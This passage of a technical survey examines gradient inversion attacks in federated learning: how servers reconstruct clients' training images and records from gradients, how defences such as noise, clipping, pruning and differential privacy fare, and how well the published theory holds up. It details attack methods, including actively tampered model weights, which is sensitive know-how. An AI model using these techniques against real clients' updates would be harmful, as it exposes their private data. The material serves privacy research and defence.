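Their experiments show that testing a defence against a single attack can be misleading. They attacked an image classifier with four methods and measured the reconstruction error (lower is better for the attacker). For batches of eight, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the gradient looked effective against their own attack, which had an error of 0.29, and against the attack by Geiping and colleagues, which had 0.31. But *Robbing the Fed*, an attack by an active server, still achieved 0.16. The ranking reversed against dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. There, *Robbing the Fed* had an error of about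 0.3 and their own attack between 0.16 and 0.19. They therefore rate each defence by the attack that does best against it.

For two-layer networks with random weights, they also compare theoretical upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error. They treat reconstruction as an inverse problem, in which the attacker has to recover an unknown batch from the output of a known function after the defence has altered that output. The upper bound is the error that the tensor method of Wang and colleagues achieves on the hardest batch. The lower bound is meant to be an error that no method can beat, whatever its running time. If the two agree, the tensor method is as good as any attack could be, and whatever protection remains comes from the defence.

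The lower bound requires random noise of standard deviation σ on every gradient entry. In the network analyzed, the total squared effect of one example's d inputs on the gradient is about Md, or M per input. The Cramér–Rao inequality then implies that an estimate of one input has a squared error of at least about σ²/M. Summing over all d inputs and taking the square root gives σ√(d/M). In the table, σ₀ is the noise that the client adds, C is the clipping limit, and ‖G‖ is the length of the gradient. The table omits constants and logarithms.

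| Defence | Error of the tensor method | Lower bound with noise σ |
|---|---|---|
| None | B√(d/M) | σ√(d/M) |
| Noise | (B + σ₀)√(d/M) | σ√(d/M) |
| Clipping | B√(d/M) | σ·max(1, ‖G‖/C)·√(d/M) |
| Clipping and noise | (B + σ₀·max(1, ‖G‖/C))√(d/M) | σ·max(1, ‖G‖/C)·√(d/M) |
| Dropout of a share p | B√(d/((1 − p)M)) | σ√(d/((1 − p)M)) |
| Pruning | unknown | σ√(d/((1 − q)M)) |

Clipping scales the whole gradient by one factor, which does not affect the tensor method. It helps only in combination with noise, because the noise is then larger relative to the clipped gradient. Noise alone has to be strong to protect the data, because the attacker averages it over M neurons. Dropout makes the network effectively narrower. Switching off 90 per cent of the neurons raises both bounds by a factor of about three, and the attacker can offset this if the network is wide enough. Pruning sets the smallest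 gradient entries to zero, and q is the share of the gradient's squared sensitivity to the data that is lost with them. This share can be small even when the client prunes most entries. The upper bound for pruning is missing because of a gap in the proof for one method, so its absence is not evidence that the data are safe.

In the experiments, pruning protected the data better than noise did and harmed training less. For batches of four, the best attack had a reconstruction error of 0.27 when the client pruned 99 per cent of the gradient, and 0.22 under noise of 0.1. The model's final training loss was 0.94 with pruning and 1.76 with noise. This ranking applies only to the four attacks tested.

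Liu and colleagues correctly describe the bounds as matching in the input dimension and the width, but the upper bound grows with the batch size B and the lower one does not. We therefore cannot tell from the theory whether a larger batch hides information or only makes the tensor method less accurate. Without noise the lower bound is zero, so it gives no reason to think that an exact gradient lacks any information about the data. The Cramér–Rao inequality also applies only to unbiased estimates, which are right on average. An attacker who favours plausible data is biased and can do better. Even a guess of all zeros is never off by more than 1, because the examples have length 1, whereas the lower bound grows without limit as the noise increases.

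### Differential privacy

A randomised procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if changing one example in the data raises the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. To achieve this in training, the client usually clips each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum.

The guarantee limits how much the server's observations can depend on any one example. No amount of computation on those observations can increase that dependence. For example, if ε = 1 and δ = 0, and the server has narrowed one example down to two equally likely candidates, it will pick the right one at most 73 per cent of the time, however long it computes.

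*Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors* (Ziller, Riess and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition of robustness to reconstruction, which bounds the success probability of every possible attack. It considers a worst-case attacker who has a list that includes the true example and starts with a one in ten chance of guessing it. When the noise is as large as the clipping limit, one gradient raises this chance to at most 38.9 per cent, and ten gradients raise it to 97 per cent. With a hundred times as much noise, one gradient raises it only to 10.2 per cent. If an attacker has no list and reads an example of 1,000 numbers directly from the noisy gradient, the expected correlation between the resulting picture and the original is at most 3.2 per cent at the lower of these noise levels.

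Differential privacy prevents reconstruction if the noise is strong enough, but it isn't necessary. Liu and colleagues describe a linear network whose gradient reveals only the sum of the training examples. The gradient has no noise and is not differentially private, yet nobody can split the sum into its parts without outside knowledge. They also argue that differential privacy requires too much noise in this setting. For their two-layer network, they show that noise with a variance proportional to M is enough, but not that less noise would fail. Noise of that size is roughly √M times as large as a typical gradient entry.

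### A theory of "attack complexity"

In *Deciphering the Interplay between Attack and Protection Complexity in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) seem to offer a theorem that connects noise to the attacker's effort, which the information view lacks. They introduce attack complexity as the minimum computational and data resources that an attacker needs, but formally define it much more narrowly, as the smallest number of iterations T after which the reconstruction error, averaged over all the iterations so far, is below a chosen threshold. The attacker is a server that runs gradient matching.

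Their proofs rest on two assumptions. The first is that the distance between two datasets is always within constant factors of the distance between their gradients. Different data then always have different gradients, which rules out silent layers, the impostors of Pan and colleagues, and every other case in which information is missing. The second fixes how fast the attacker's search converges by assuming that the total mismatch over T iterations grows like T^p for some constant p.

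From these they derive an inequality for the average error E:

E ≥ aΔ − b/T^(1−p)

Here Δ is the size of the noise in the gradient, and a and b are constants. If the attacker fits the noisy gradient as if it were exact, the error stays above aΔ in the long run, no matter how many iterations the attacker runs.

The lower bound on iterations is T^(1−p) ≥ b/(4E − aΔ), apart from a statistical correction. The proof assumes that T^(1−p) is already at least 2b/(aΔ). Then E is at least aΔ/2, so 4E − aΔ is at least aΔ, and the bound is at most b/(aΔ). This is half of what the proof assumed, so the theorem adds nothing to its premise. The matching "upper bound" comes from the same inequality for E, which bounds the error from below, so it does not show that any number of iterations is enough.

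Even a correct version of the theorem would not set a minimum amount of computation for all attacks, because a faster algorithm would violate its assumption about convergence. For example, dividing a fully connected layer's weight gradients by its bias gradient recovers a single example in one step, regardless of how fast gradient matching converges.

Zhang and colleagues' result for the noise term cannot hold as stated for large models. They argue that a given level of privacy requires a squared distortion proportional to the number of weights, but they also place the original and distorted gradients on a sphere of radius 1, where the squared distance between two points is at most 4. They ran no experiments and left the constants undetermined.

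### Telling missing information from a missing algorithm

Reconstructing the data from a gradient without extra knowledge refutes the claim that the gradient lacks the data. *SPEAR* did this for whole batches. Dropout had seemed to be a defence, but Valadi and colleagues report that other researchers showed an attacker can infer from small-batch updates which neurons it switched off, so the information was still there.

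An attack that uses outside knowledge is weaker evidence that the gradient contains the training data, because part of the reconstruction may come from that knowledge. For example, the attacker's image model may supply a plausible face that the gradient did not contain.

Finding a different batch with the same gradient proves that the gradient lacks the information needed to identify the original batch. A list of failed attacks does not prove this. Anyone can check the proof by computing both gradients. It doesn't depend on a conjecture such as P ≠ NP, and no better algorithm can overturn it. Only a change in the assumptions can help the attacker, such as access to a second gradient or the knowledge that pixels are whole numbers.

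## Does batch size make inversion exponentially hard? Evidence from ReLU networks

The three views predict different effects of batch size. If computing time is the obstacle, an attack's running time should grow steeply with the batch. If network structure makes inversion easy, running time should grow slowly until the batch is too big for the layer. If information is the limit, attacks should fail beyond some batch size whatever the algorithm. Networks that begin with a fully connected ReLU layer are the best place to compare these predictions, because researchers have attacked them in several different ways since 2022.

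### Guessing which neurons an example leaves silent

After the server factors the gradient into two matrices, it still needs the B × B matrix Q that converts them into the sensitivity matrix D and the data. *SPEAR* finds Q one column at a time, using the zeros that ReLU creates in D.

The left-hand table, L, has one row per neuron and B columns, each an unknown weighted sum of the columns of D. The server can therefore produce other weighted sums of D's columns by combining L's columns. It needs to find the weights that give a single column of D, because those weights are a column of Q, up to scale.

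To find the columns of D, the server picks B − 1 neurons at random and computes the weighted sum of L's columns that equals zero at all of them. With B weights and B − 1 conditions, this sum is normally unique up to scale. If one example in the batch activates none of the chosen neurons, its column of D is zero at all of them, so the sum must be a multiple of that column.

The table shows a batch of three examples and a layer of six neurons. Each guess uses two neurons.

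| Neuron | D, example 1 | D, example 2 | D, example 3 | Result of guessing neurons 1 and 2 | Result of guessing neurons 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The server cannot see D, only the results of its guesses. Neurons 1 and 2 give a column with an extra zero at neuron 3, which the server did not impose. Neurons 1 and 4 give only the two zeros it imposed. No neuron here responds to just one example, so dividing weight gradients by bias gradients would not recover any example.

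Correct guesses are much easier to tell from wrong ones in a wider layer. With 400 neurons and a batch of 20, a correct guess gives about 200 zeros and a wrong one usually gives 19. At this width, *SPEAR* keeps a result only if at least 39.5 per cent of its entries are zero, a threshold that rejects a true column less than once in 100,000 times.

A few blends can still pass by chance, so the server starts with the B sparsest candidates that are linearly independent. It sets their scales using the bias gradient, since the columns of D must add up to B times the bias gradient. This gives a complete Q and batch. The server then runs the batch through the first layer and checks that each neuron's input is positive exactly where D is nonzero, as it should be. If some entries disagree, it swaps candidates one at a time as long as the agreement improves. Finally, it can compute the batch's gradient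 and compare it with the one it received.

### The cost of guessing

If half the entries of D are zero, in random positions, a particular example activates none of the B − 1 chosen neurons with probability 1/2^(B−1). A guess succeeds if this happens for at least one of the B examples, so it succeeds with probability of about B/2^(B−1), and the first success takes about 2^(B−1)/B guesses.

Recovering the whole batch takes longer because the server keeps finding columns it already has. Collecting all B columns takes B(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/B) successes on average, as in the coupon collector problem.

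| Batch size | Guesses for the first column | Guesses for the whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 1,500 |
| 16 | 2,000 | 110,000 |
| 20 | 26,000 | 1.9 million |
| 30 | 18 million | 2.1 billion |

For a batch of 16, *SPEAR* gives 180,000 guesses, which includes a cautious allowance for guesses that fail because the chosen rows are linearly dependent. In the paper's experiments with 2,000 neurons, the number of guesses followed the formula closely.

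With 200 neurons, the attack needed about 20 times as many guesses, probably mostly because some examples silence fewer neurons than others. An example silences 100 of the 200 neurons on average, but a batch of 20 typically includes one that silences only about 87. By the same kind of counting, finding that example's column takes about 25 million guesses, compared with 500,000 for a column in a very wide layer.

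With 200 neurons, the attack recovered 99 per cent of batches of 20 but only 63 per cent of batches of 24, because more batches needed over two billion guesses, the most the experiments allowed. A batch of 20 small photographs took under two minutes. At the same speed, a batch of 50 would take thousands of years.

The amount of computation depends very little on anything except B. The attack recovered 99 per cent of batches of 20 photographs at 720 × 720 pixels in less than three minutes per batch, because Q has the same size at any resolution. Batches from a single class, which are difficult for many other attacks, were no harder to recover. On a network in training, batches of ten digits often took fewer guesses than at the start of training, though performance dropped slightly when some examples came to activate most of the neurons.

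With unlimited guesses, the method could recover much larger batches. It can find a column only if that column's example silences at least B − 1 neurons, and a random example silences about half the layer. *SPEAR* reports that its method succeeds with high probability when the batch is smaller than the layer, but its own formula for the failure rate puts the limit nearer half the layer's width. Below that limit, the first layer's gradient and weights almost always determine the batch, so the data are identifiable even when this method would need too many guesses to recover them.

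The attack needs much less computation when the server makes better guesses. In one test, the server first ran the gradient-matching attack of Geiping and colleagues to get rough versions of the images. It used these to estimate which neurons each example probably leaves inactive, then drew its guesses only from those neurons. It recovered all ten batches of 50 with 400 neurons, and six of ten batches of 100 with 2,000 neurons. In the four failures, more than 97 of the 100 columns were still correct. The gradient-matching attack favours smooth images, so this shortcut needs some knowledge of the data.

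### Searching instead of guessing

*SPEAR++* keeps the factorization and the final checks but replaces the random guesses with dictionary learning, which represents a table of data as sparse combinations of a few unknown patterns, called the dictionary. In a gradient, each row of L is a combination of the rows of Q⁻¹, with the entries of D as coefficients.

The server looks for a list of weights q that gives L·q as many zeros as possible. The number of zeros hardly ever changes when q changes slightly, so it can't guide a gradual search. The attack therefore minimises the sum of the absolute values of the entries of L·q, which does change gradually. It first transforms L so that L·q has Euclidean length 1 whenever q does. Among lists of equal Euclidean length, this sum is small when only a few entries are far from zero. For example, it is 1 for (1, 0) but 1.41 for (0.71, 0.71). A sparse column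 of D is therefore a local minimum of the sum, and the server can reach it by starting at a random q and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the sum.

The experiments ran 500 steps from each of a million random starts per batch. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 batches that two versions of the downhill search recovered almost exactly.

| Neurons | Batch size | Adaptive steps | Plain gradient descent |
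|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% | 25% |
| 200 | 25 | 77% | 0% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0% | 0% |
| 4,000 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% | 77% |

With 200 neurons, the new method is only slightly better than guessing. Its advantage comes from wide layers. At a batch size of 65, guessing would take about 10²⁰ attempts, while the new method recovered every batch with a million starts.

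*SPEAR++* concludes that the running time is polynomial in the batch size. This is plausible, but the experiments do not measure it. Each step takes only about MB multiplications for a layer of M neurons and a batch of size B, but the experiments used the same number of starts for every batch size. The table therefore shows which batch sizes the attack can handle with that many starts, and the number that larger batches would need is unknown.

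The last row shows that some of the failures come from the search. The two versions had the same gradients, objective and number of starts, but one recovered eleven times as many batches as the other. When one version recovered a batch that the other missed, the gradient must have contained enough information to recover it.

Both attacks can still work when gradients are clipped or noisy. Clipping an example's gradient only multiplies its column of D by a constant, so the zeros stay where they are and neither attack is affected. *SPEAR* also tested batches of 20 with random noise about as large as a typical gradient entry in the first layer. With looser thresholds, it still reconstructed images at about 29 decibels, well above the level at which they become recognisable. Under the same noise, *SPEAR++* succeeded on 75 per cent of batches of 20. It also succeeded on 88 per cent of batches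 of 150 with 4,000 neurons, but with noise only about a tenth as large as a typical entry. Nobody has shown that the attacks tolerate as much noise on large batches as on small ones.

### An NP-hard problem with easy instances

Dictionary learning is NP-hard, but as with the 3SAT networks, the proof relies on specially built instances, which the activations of an untrained network on ordinary photographs do not resemble. In 2012, Daniel Spielman, Huan Wang and John Wright gave a polynomial-time method for instances whose coefficients are random and sparse enough. *SPEAR* notes that a gradient, with about half its entries non-zero, is not sparse enough for this result. Later theorems allow denser coefficients if the table has many more rows than the dictionary has patterns, which for a gradient means many more neurons than examples. When this ratio falls, valleys appear that do not correspond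 to any example. Consistent with this, *SPEAR++* found more false candidates in narrower layers.

These theorems do not fully cover gradients, because they assume that the zeros fall independently, and real activations are related. Two nearly identical photographs can activate the same neurons. Their columns of D then have zeros in the same places, and so does every blend of the two. Any set of rows where one photograph's column is zero is also zero for the other, so neither attack can separate them, however wide the layer is. This does not happen in a typical batch, but it might in a burst of photos from one phone.

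### Separating the voices at a party

*Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2022) separates the images in a batch without using the zeros in D. It compares the gradient to recordings from several microphones at a party. Each microphone picks up a different mixture of the same voices, and each neuron's gradient is a different mixture of the same images. Independent component analysis, a standard method for separating voices, searches for combinations of the recordings that look as little like a bell curve as possible, because a mixture of independent signals usually looks more like a bell curve than the signals themselves do.

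The attack searches over a B × B matrix and favors images that are smooth and differ from each other. It works with a passive server. Its reconstructions are approximate. The table gives their perceptual distance from the originals (lower is better for the attacker) for a network with 256 neurons in its first layer.

| Dataset and attack | B = 8 | B = 32 | B = 64 | B = 128 | B = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
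| CIFAR-10, cocktail party | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Tiny ImageNet, cocktail party | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Tiny ImageNet, gradient matching | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Larger images help the attacker here. Kariyappa and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the size of the search doesn't depend on the number of pixels. Another likely reason is that the method treats every pixel as a sample for learning the mixture, and a Tiny ImageNet image has four times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image.

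The method's name is a little misleading, because most of its power comes from simple assumptions about photographs. Removing the preference for non-Gaussian signals raised the distance only from 0.08 to 0.09. Removing the preference for smooth images raised it to 0.37, and removing the preference for images that differ from one another raised it to 0.55, because the attack kept finding the same picture.

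The attack also extends to VGG-16, a convolutional network with fully connected layers near its end. The server recovers the inputs to the first fully connected layer, then searches for images that would produce them. It recovered those inputs almost perfectly for most examples, even in batches of 1,024, but the reconstructed images were only moderately good. Their distance from the originals was 0.48 for batches of 32 and 0.51 for batches of 1,024. Since batch size made almost no difference, the obstacle was the convolutional part of the network.

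In the 2022 version of their paper, Kariyappa and colleagues wrote that the hardness of inverting large batches is "not an inherent privacy property" of federated learning, but a technical limitation of existing attacks. The introduction and conclusion of the version published in 2023 have no such sentence, though the paper still concludes that averaging over many examples is not enough to protect the data. The 2022 claim is right for batches much smaller than the layer's width, and later exact attacks support it, but it is too strong in general. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that their attack needs at least as many neurons as examples, and Pan and colleagues proved that some batches with more examples than the layer has neurons cannot be recovered by any attack.

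This attack failed at much lower noise levels than *SPEAR* did. For batches of eight, noise about a fifth the size of a typical gradient entry raised the distance from 0.08 to 0.47. The formal privacy guarantee at that level is practically worthless (ε of about 6,000), so the failure is a weakness of the attack and doesn't show that the client is safe.

### Peeling a batch apart

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack starts from neurons that only one example activates. It then adapts a method for decoding Luby transform codes, which let a receiver recover a message even when some of its pieces are lost. The attack requires no guessing or gradient-based optimization.

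In the earlier batch of (2, −1, 3) and (0, 1, 1), one neuron blends the two examples into a weight gradient of (1, 1, 3) and a bias gradient of 2. If another neuron responds only to the first example, dividing that neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives (2, −1, 3). The server then runs this example through its own copy of the network and calculates that it contributed (1, −0.5, 1.5) to the blended neuron's weight gradient and 0.5 to its bias gradient. Subtracting these contributions leaves (0, 1.5, 1.5) and 1.5, and dividing again gives (0, 1, 1). In a larger batch, each subtraction can expose further examples.

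Subtracting a wrong candidate would corrupt every later step, so the server checks each candidate first. For every possible label, it calculates the bias gradients the candidate would produce at the neurons it came from. These match the observed gradients exactly only when the candidate is a true example, not a blend, and the label is correct, so the check also recovers the labels.

The attack runs in polynomial time. Each round requires divisions and some passes through the network, and at most B rounds can recover anything. The attack fails only when no remaining neuron responds to exactly one unrecovered example.

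If every neuron responded to each example with probability one half, the attack could almost never start on a large batch, because the chance that a given neuron responds to exactly one of 100 examples is about one in 10²⁸. But the pixel values in real photographs are all positive, so the photographs share a large component, roughly the average image. A neuron whose weights point away from the average image responds only to unusual pictures, and the attack can start from those.

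The next table gives the average share of examples that a passive server recovered from a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons.

| Dataset | B = 64 | B = 128 | B = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| HARUS (smartphone motion records) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
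| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The range of 94 to 100 per cent for batches of up to 128 therefore holds for ImageNet but not for photographs in general, and images of digits are far safer. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi describe the passive server's network as honestly trained, but they tested it with freshly initialised weights, so the results apply to the first round of training and may not apply to later ones.

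Doubling the batch size from 128 to 256 protects most of the examples. In one batch of 256, the attack recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 examples over five rounds, for a total of 61, and then stalled. It recovers unusual examples first, such as very dark pictures, so the average recovery rate understates the risk to a client whose data is unlike everyone else's.

### What changes when the server is active

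An active server can create the sparsity these attacks need instead of leaving it to chance. A neuron responds to an example when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold equal to minus the neuron's bias. The server chooses the biases, so it can raise the threshold until only a few examples in a hundred exceed it. To do this, it needs only a rough estimate of how the weighted sums vary, which it can get from the weights and the range of pixel values or by measuring a batch of similar data. The client then computes and returns its gradient as usual, but many neurons now respond to only one or two examples.

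Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi set the thresholds to follow a pattern from the theory of Luby transform codes. In its ideal form, half the neurons respond to two examples, a sixth to three, and so on, so that each subtraction tends to expose the next example. When the server set the thresholds without any data, it recovered 98 per cent of ImageNet batches of 300, compared with 12 per cent for the passive server. When it used one batch of similar data to set them, it recovered complete batches of up to 512 motion records. Each neuron can yield at most one example, so 1,000 neurons can yield at most 1,000. For CIFAR-10 batches of 1,024, the server recovered about 47 per cent.

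Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, go beyond the number of neurons by attacking over several rounds. They focus on tables of numbers, such as census records, because these are hard to reconstruct with other attacks. The SPEAR attacks need a batch no larger than the number of inputs, and each house sale in one of the paper's datasets has only 18 inputs. An attacker also can't tell by looking whether a reconstructed row is real, as they could with a face.

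The server gives all neurons in the first layer the same weights but different biases, so their activation boundaries are parallel planes that cut the data into slices. Two neighbouring neurons respond to the same examples except for those in the slice between them, so rescaling and subtracting their gradients leaves a weighted sum of the examples in that slice. For the subtraction to work, the server also sets the later layers to treat every example alike. In the next round, it ignores the empty slices and cuts the others more finely.

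It then has to decide when a slice contains only one example. Suppose a slice contains two examples and its sum is 2x₁ + 3x₂. In the next round, the server sends new random weights for the last layer, which changes the multipliers to, say, 1 and 4. If the new planes separate the examples, the new slices give x₁ and 4x₂, which the server can combine to get the old sum. If the examples are still together, the new slice gives x₁ + 4x₂, which is not a multiple of the old sum. If the examples in the slice are linearly independent, the test is certain, apart from coincidences of probability zero and rounding errors.

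With 1,000 neurons, the attack recovered all 2,048 of a client's census records in 11 rounds and certified them in the twelfth. An older attack by some of the same researchers took 20 rounds, even when given the smallest gap between records along the chosen direction, which a real attacker would not know. When the gap it was given was too large, about 8 per cent of its reconstructions were false, and the attacker could not tell which. On the motion records, rounding errors prevented both attacks from recovering every record.

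This doesn't contradict the limits for a single gradient, because each round gives the server new equations about the same data. The attack works only if the client uses the same examples in every round, as Diana and colleagues assume. A hospital that computes its gradient on all its records each time would be exposed, whereas a phone may take part only once. They also assume that clients do not inspect the weights they receive, but a first layer whose neurons all have the same weights would be easy to spot.

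### How far the cost grows

The table compares the attacks by batch size. Running times are hard to compare because the papers used different hardware and definitions of success.

| Attack | Server | How the work grows with B | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SPEAR* | passive | exponential, about 2^(B−1) guesses times a slowly growing factor | about 25 examples |
| *SPEAR++* | passive | polynomial for each start, unknown number of starts | between 65 and 100 with 1,000 neurons, around 200 with 4,000 |
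| Kariyappa and colleagues | passive | polynomial for each step, approximate results | at most as many examples as neurons |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | passive | polynomial | between 128 and 256 photographs with 1,000 neurons |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | active | polynomial | several hundred with 1,000 neurons |
| Diana and colleagues | active, many rounds | more rounds for larger batches | 2,048 records in the largest test |

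The exponential growth in computation therefore came from the guessing, not from the problem of inverting these gradients. Li and colleagues' estimate of B⁹ was already polynomial, and the newer attacks avoid growth that steep. In 2024, *SPEAR* suggested that very large batches might make reconstruction computationally intractable. A year later, *SPEAR++* recovered batches six times as large.

All the passive attacks fail well before the batch reaches the width of the layer. The width that *SPEAR++* needs grows faster than the batch, from about 8 neurons per example for the smallest network to about 20 for the largest. For batch sizes between those at which these attacks fail and roughly half the width, the gradient probably determines the batch, but nobody can compute it. For example, with batches of 150 photographs and a layer of 1,000 neurons, exhaustive guessing would almost certainly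 recover a batch after about 10⁴⁵ guesses, but *SPEAR++* recovered none.

No proof settles whether this range is hard on average, like the tensors that Wein studied, or whether a better algorithm could handle it. Results so far favour a better algorithm, and an obvious candidate is peeling followed by a dictionary-learning attack. When peeling stalls, the server is left with the gradient of a smaller batch, which it could pass to the second attack. On CIFAR-10, peeling a batch of 128 leaves about 43 examples, and *SPEAR++* handles 65 at the same width. The combination could still fail, because the leftover examples are the typical ones, which activate similar neurons and may be harder to separate than a random 43. Neither paper reports trying it.

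## Does prior knowledge of the data remove the difficulty? Evidence from images and text

*SPEAR* uses only the gradient and the weights, so it would reconstruct a batch of random noise as easily as a batch of photographs. Most attackers also know what kind of data they are looking for, such as photographs, English sentences or answers on a scale from one to five. This knowledge can rule out wrong batches that fit the gradient and shorten the search for the right one.

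The one-neuron network from the discussion of shared gradients illustrates both effects. Its true batch is (3, 1) and (1, 1). Suppose the server knows the two targets. If the inputs can be any real numbers, infinitely many other batches produce the same gradient. If the server knows that the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 3, only two batches remain: the true one, and the batch of (1, 3) and (2, 0). If it knows that the inputs are ratings of one to three stars, it can rule out the second batch, which contains a zero, so the gradient identifies the true batch. The search also becomes trivial, because the server can compute the gradient of each of the 81 possible batches.

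Prior knowledge can make a client's data identifiable without making them easy to find. In the 3SAT network with exactly one solution, knowing that the data are binary makes the client's example identifiable, but finding it remains hard.

### Gradient matching

The standard attack on photographs is gradient matching, which usually starts from an image of random noise. At each step, the server computes how each pixel affects the mismatch between the image's gradient and the observed one, then changes all the pixels slightly to reduce the mismatch.

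Early versions measured the mismatch by the squared distance between the two gradients. Geiping and colleagues replaced this with the angle between them and added a term that favours smooth images:

1 − (g(x) · g*) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g*‖) + α·TV(x)

Here g* is the gradient the server received, g(x) is the gradient of the candidate image x, and α sets the weight of the last term. TV(x), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is large for noise and small for most photographs. The search also keeps every pixel within the range from black to white. The only other information the attacker adds is the labels, which the attack assumes the server knows.

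Suppose the server received the gradient (2, 1), and two candidate images produce the gradients (20, 10) and (1, 2). The second candidate is closer by squared distance, at 2 against 405. But the first points in exactly the same direction as the received gradient, while the second has a cosine distance of 0.2. Geiping and colleagues argue that a gradient's length mainly reflects how well the network already fits the example, while its direction carries more information about the example's content.

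On 100 CIFAR-10 images and a trained ResNet, the new attack reached an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 14 decibels, compared with 7 for the older method. The older method did far better on a small untrained network with smooth activations, reaching 46 decibels against 18, but it dropped to 13 once that network was trained.

A trained network's weights also act as a prior. Geiping and colleagues noticed that reconstructions shifted towards typical members of their class. In the reconstructed images, a grouse had bluer feathers than in the original, and a snake and a gecko each appeared twice. Some of the detail in a reconstruction can therefore come from other people's photographs that the network was trained on.

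### Two facts about the private batch

Some early successes relied on assuming access to information that a server would not normally have. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found two such assumptions in the attack by Geiping and colleagues.

The first involves batch normalisation, which many image networks use to rescale the inputs of a layer by the mean and variance of the current batch. The published code gave the attacker the exact means and variances of the private batch, although clients have no need to send them. Huang and colleagues repeated the attack with only the averages over all the training data, which clients do release at the end of training, and got poor images. A better version estimated the batch's own statistics during the search and used the averages as a rough guide. It recovered 16 CIFAR-10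 images with some loss of detail but could not produce a recognisable version of a single ImageNet photograph.

The second assumption is that the server knows the labels. The server can calculate the label of a single image from the last layer's gradient, but known methods do not show how many images in a batch share a label. A batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images must contain repeated labels, because the dataset has only ten classes. The reconstructions were worse when the attack also had to find the labels.

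Later results confirm how much labels can matter. Bouros and Liavas tried to recover the inputs to the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 from batches of 128. One version of their attack reached a cosine similarity (1 is a perfect match) of 0.98 with the true inputs when it had the labels, and 0.68 without them. The cocktail party attack, which doesn't use labels, scored 0.93.

Both assumptions give the attacker facts about this particular batch rather than general knowledge of what photographs look like. Huang and colleagues note that the first can be harmless, since some networks don't use batch normalisation and others normalise with fixed values.

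### Learned priors

Total variation describes photographs only crudely, and a generative model, or generator, describes them better. The attacker adjusts the generator's short list of input numbers, rather than the pixels, until the generated image's gradient matches the observed one. GIAS, a 2021 attack, does this and then adjusts the generator's weights as well.

Chen and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Inversion Transcript*, train a network to reconstruct an image directly from a gradient. Its layers follow the steps of the gradient computation in reverse. The attacker needs pairs of images and gradients to train it, and Chen and Liu use 10,000. They assume that the attacker has taken over one client's connection and can feed in images there, but a server that knows the weights could compute the pairs itself. The network's output can also serve as the starting image for ordinary gradient matching.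 The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where about 20 is enough to recognise an image.

| Data and attacked network | Gradient matching from noise | Trained inversion network | Both in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 11.3 | 20.4 | 31.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.8 | 15.5 | 31.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 9.2 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 7.6 | 15.3 | 17.2 |

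The second row is the most informative. Gradient matching from noise failed on the ResNet, and the inversion network produced only a blurry guess. Starting from that guess, the same gradient matching reached 31 decibels. Most of the detail must have come from the gradient, since the guess did not contain it. Matching from noise therefore failed because the search got stuck, not because the gradient lacked the information. On ImageNet the combination did not produce recognisable images, and the experiment does not show whether the search got stuck or the gradient lacked the information.

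The benefit depends on how well the attacker's images resemble the client's. When the two sets shared only six of their eight classes, the inversion network's score on the small CIFAR-10 network fell from 20.4 to 17.4. With 1,000 training pairs instead of 10,000, its mean squared error rose from 0.010 to 0.027. The error also grew when the gradient came from different model weights than those used to make the training pairs, reaching 0.034 in the hardest CIFAR-10 test. An attacker who wants to follow a model through training would probably have to keep retraining the inversion network, which took more than an hour each time.

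### A prior that still needs help from the architecture

Clients increasingly fine-tune large pretrained networks by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and, in each layer, trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to the weight matrix. The gradient then covers only these matrices and a few other weights, so it holds less information.

Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, attack vision transformers that clients fine-tune in this way. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and marks each patch's position with a list of numbers, the positional embedding. LoRA normally freezes these embeddings, so they have no gradient. They found that searches from different starting points ended in different images with nearly identical gradients, often with patches in the wrong places. This happened with GIAS too, even though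 a generator should favour images whose patches fit together. One possible reason is that GIAS also changes the generator's weights, which weakens the prior.

To solve this, they have the server add trainable positional embeddings to every layer after the first. The gradients of these embeddings contain information about where things are in the image. The table shows the effect on GIAS, again in decibels.

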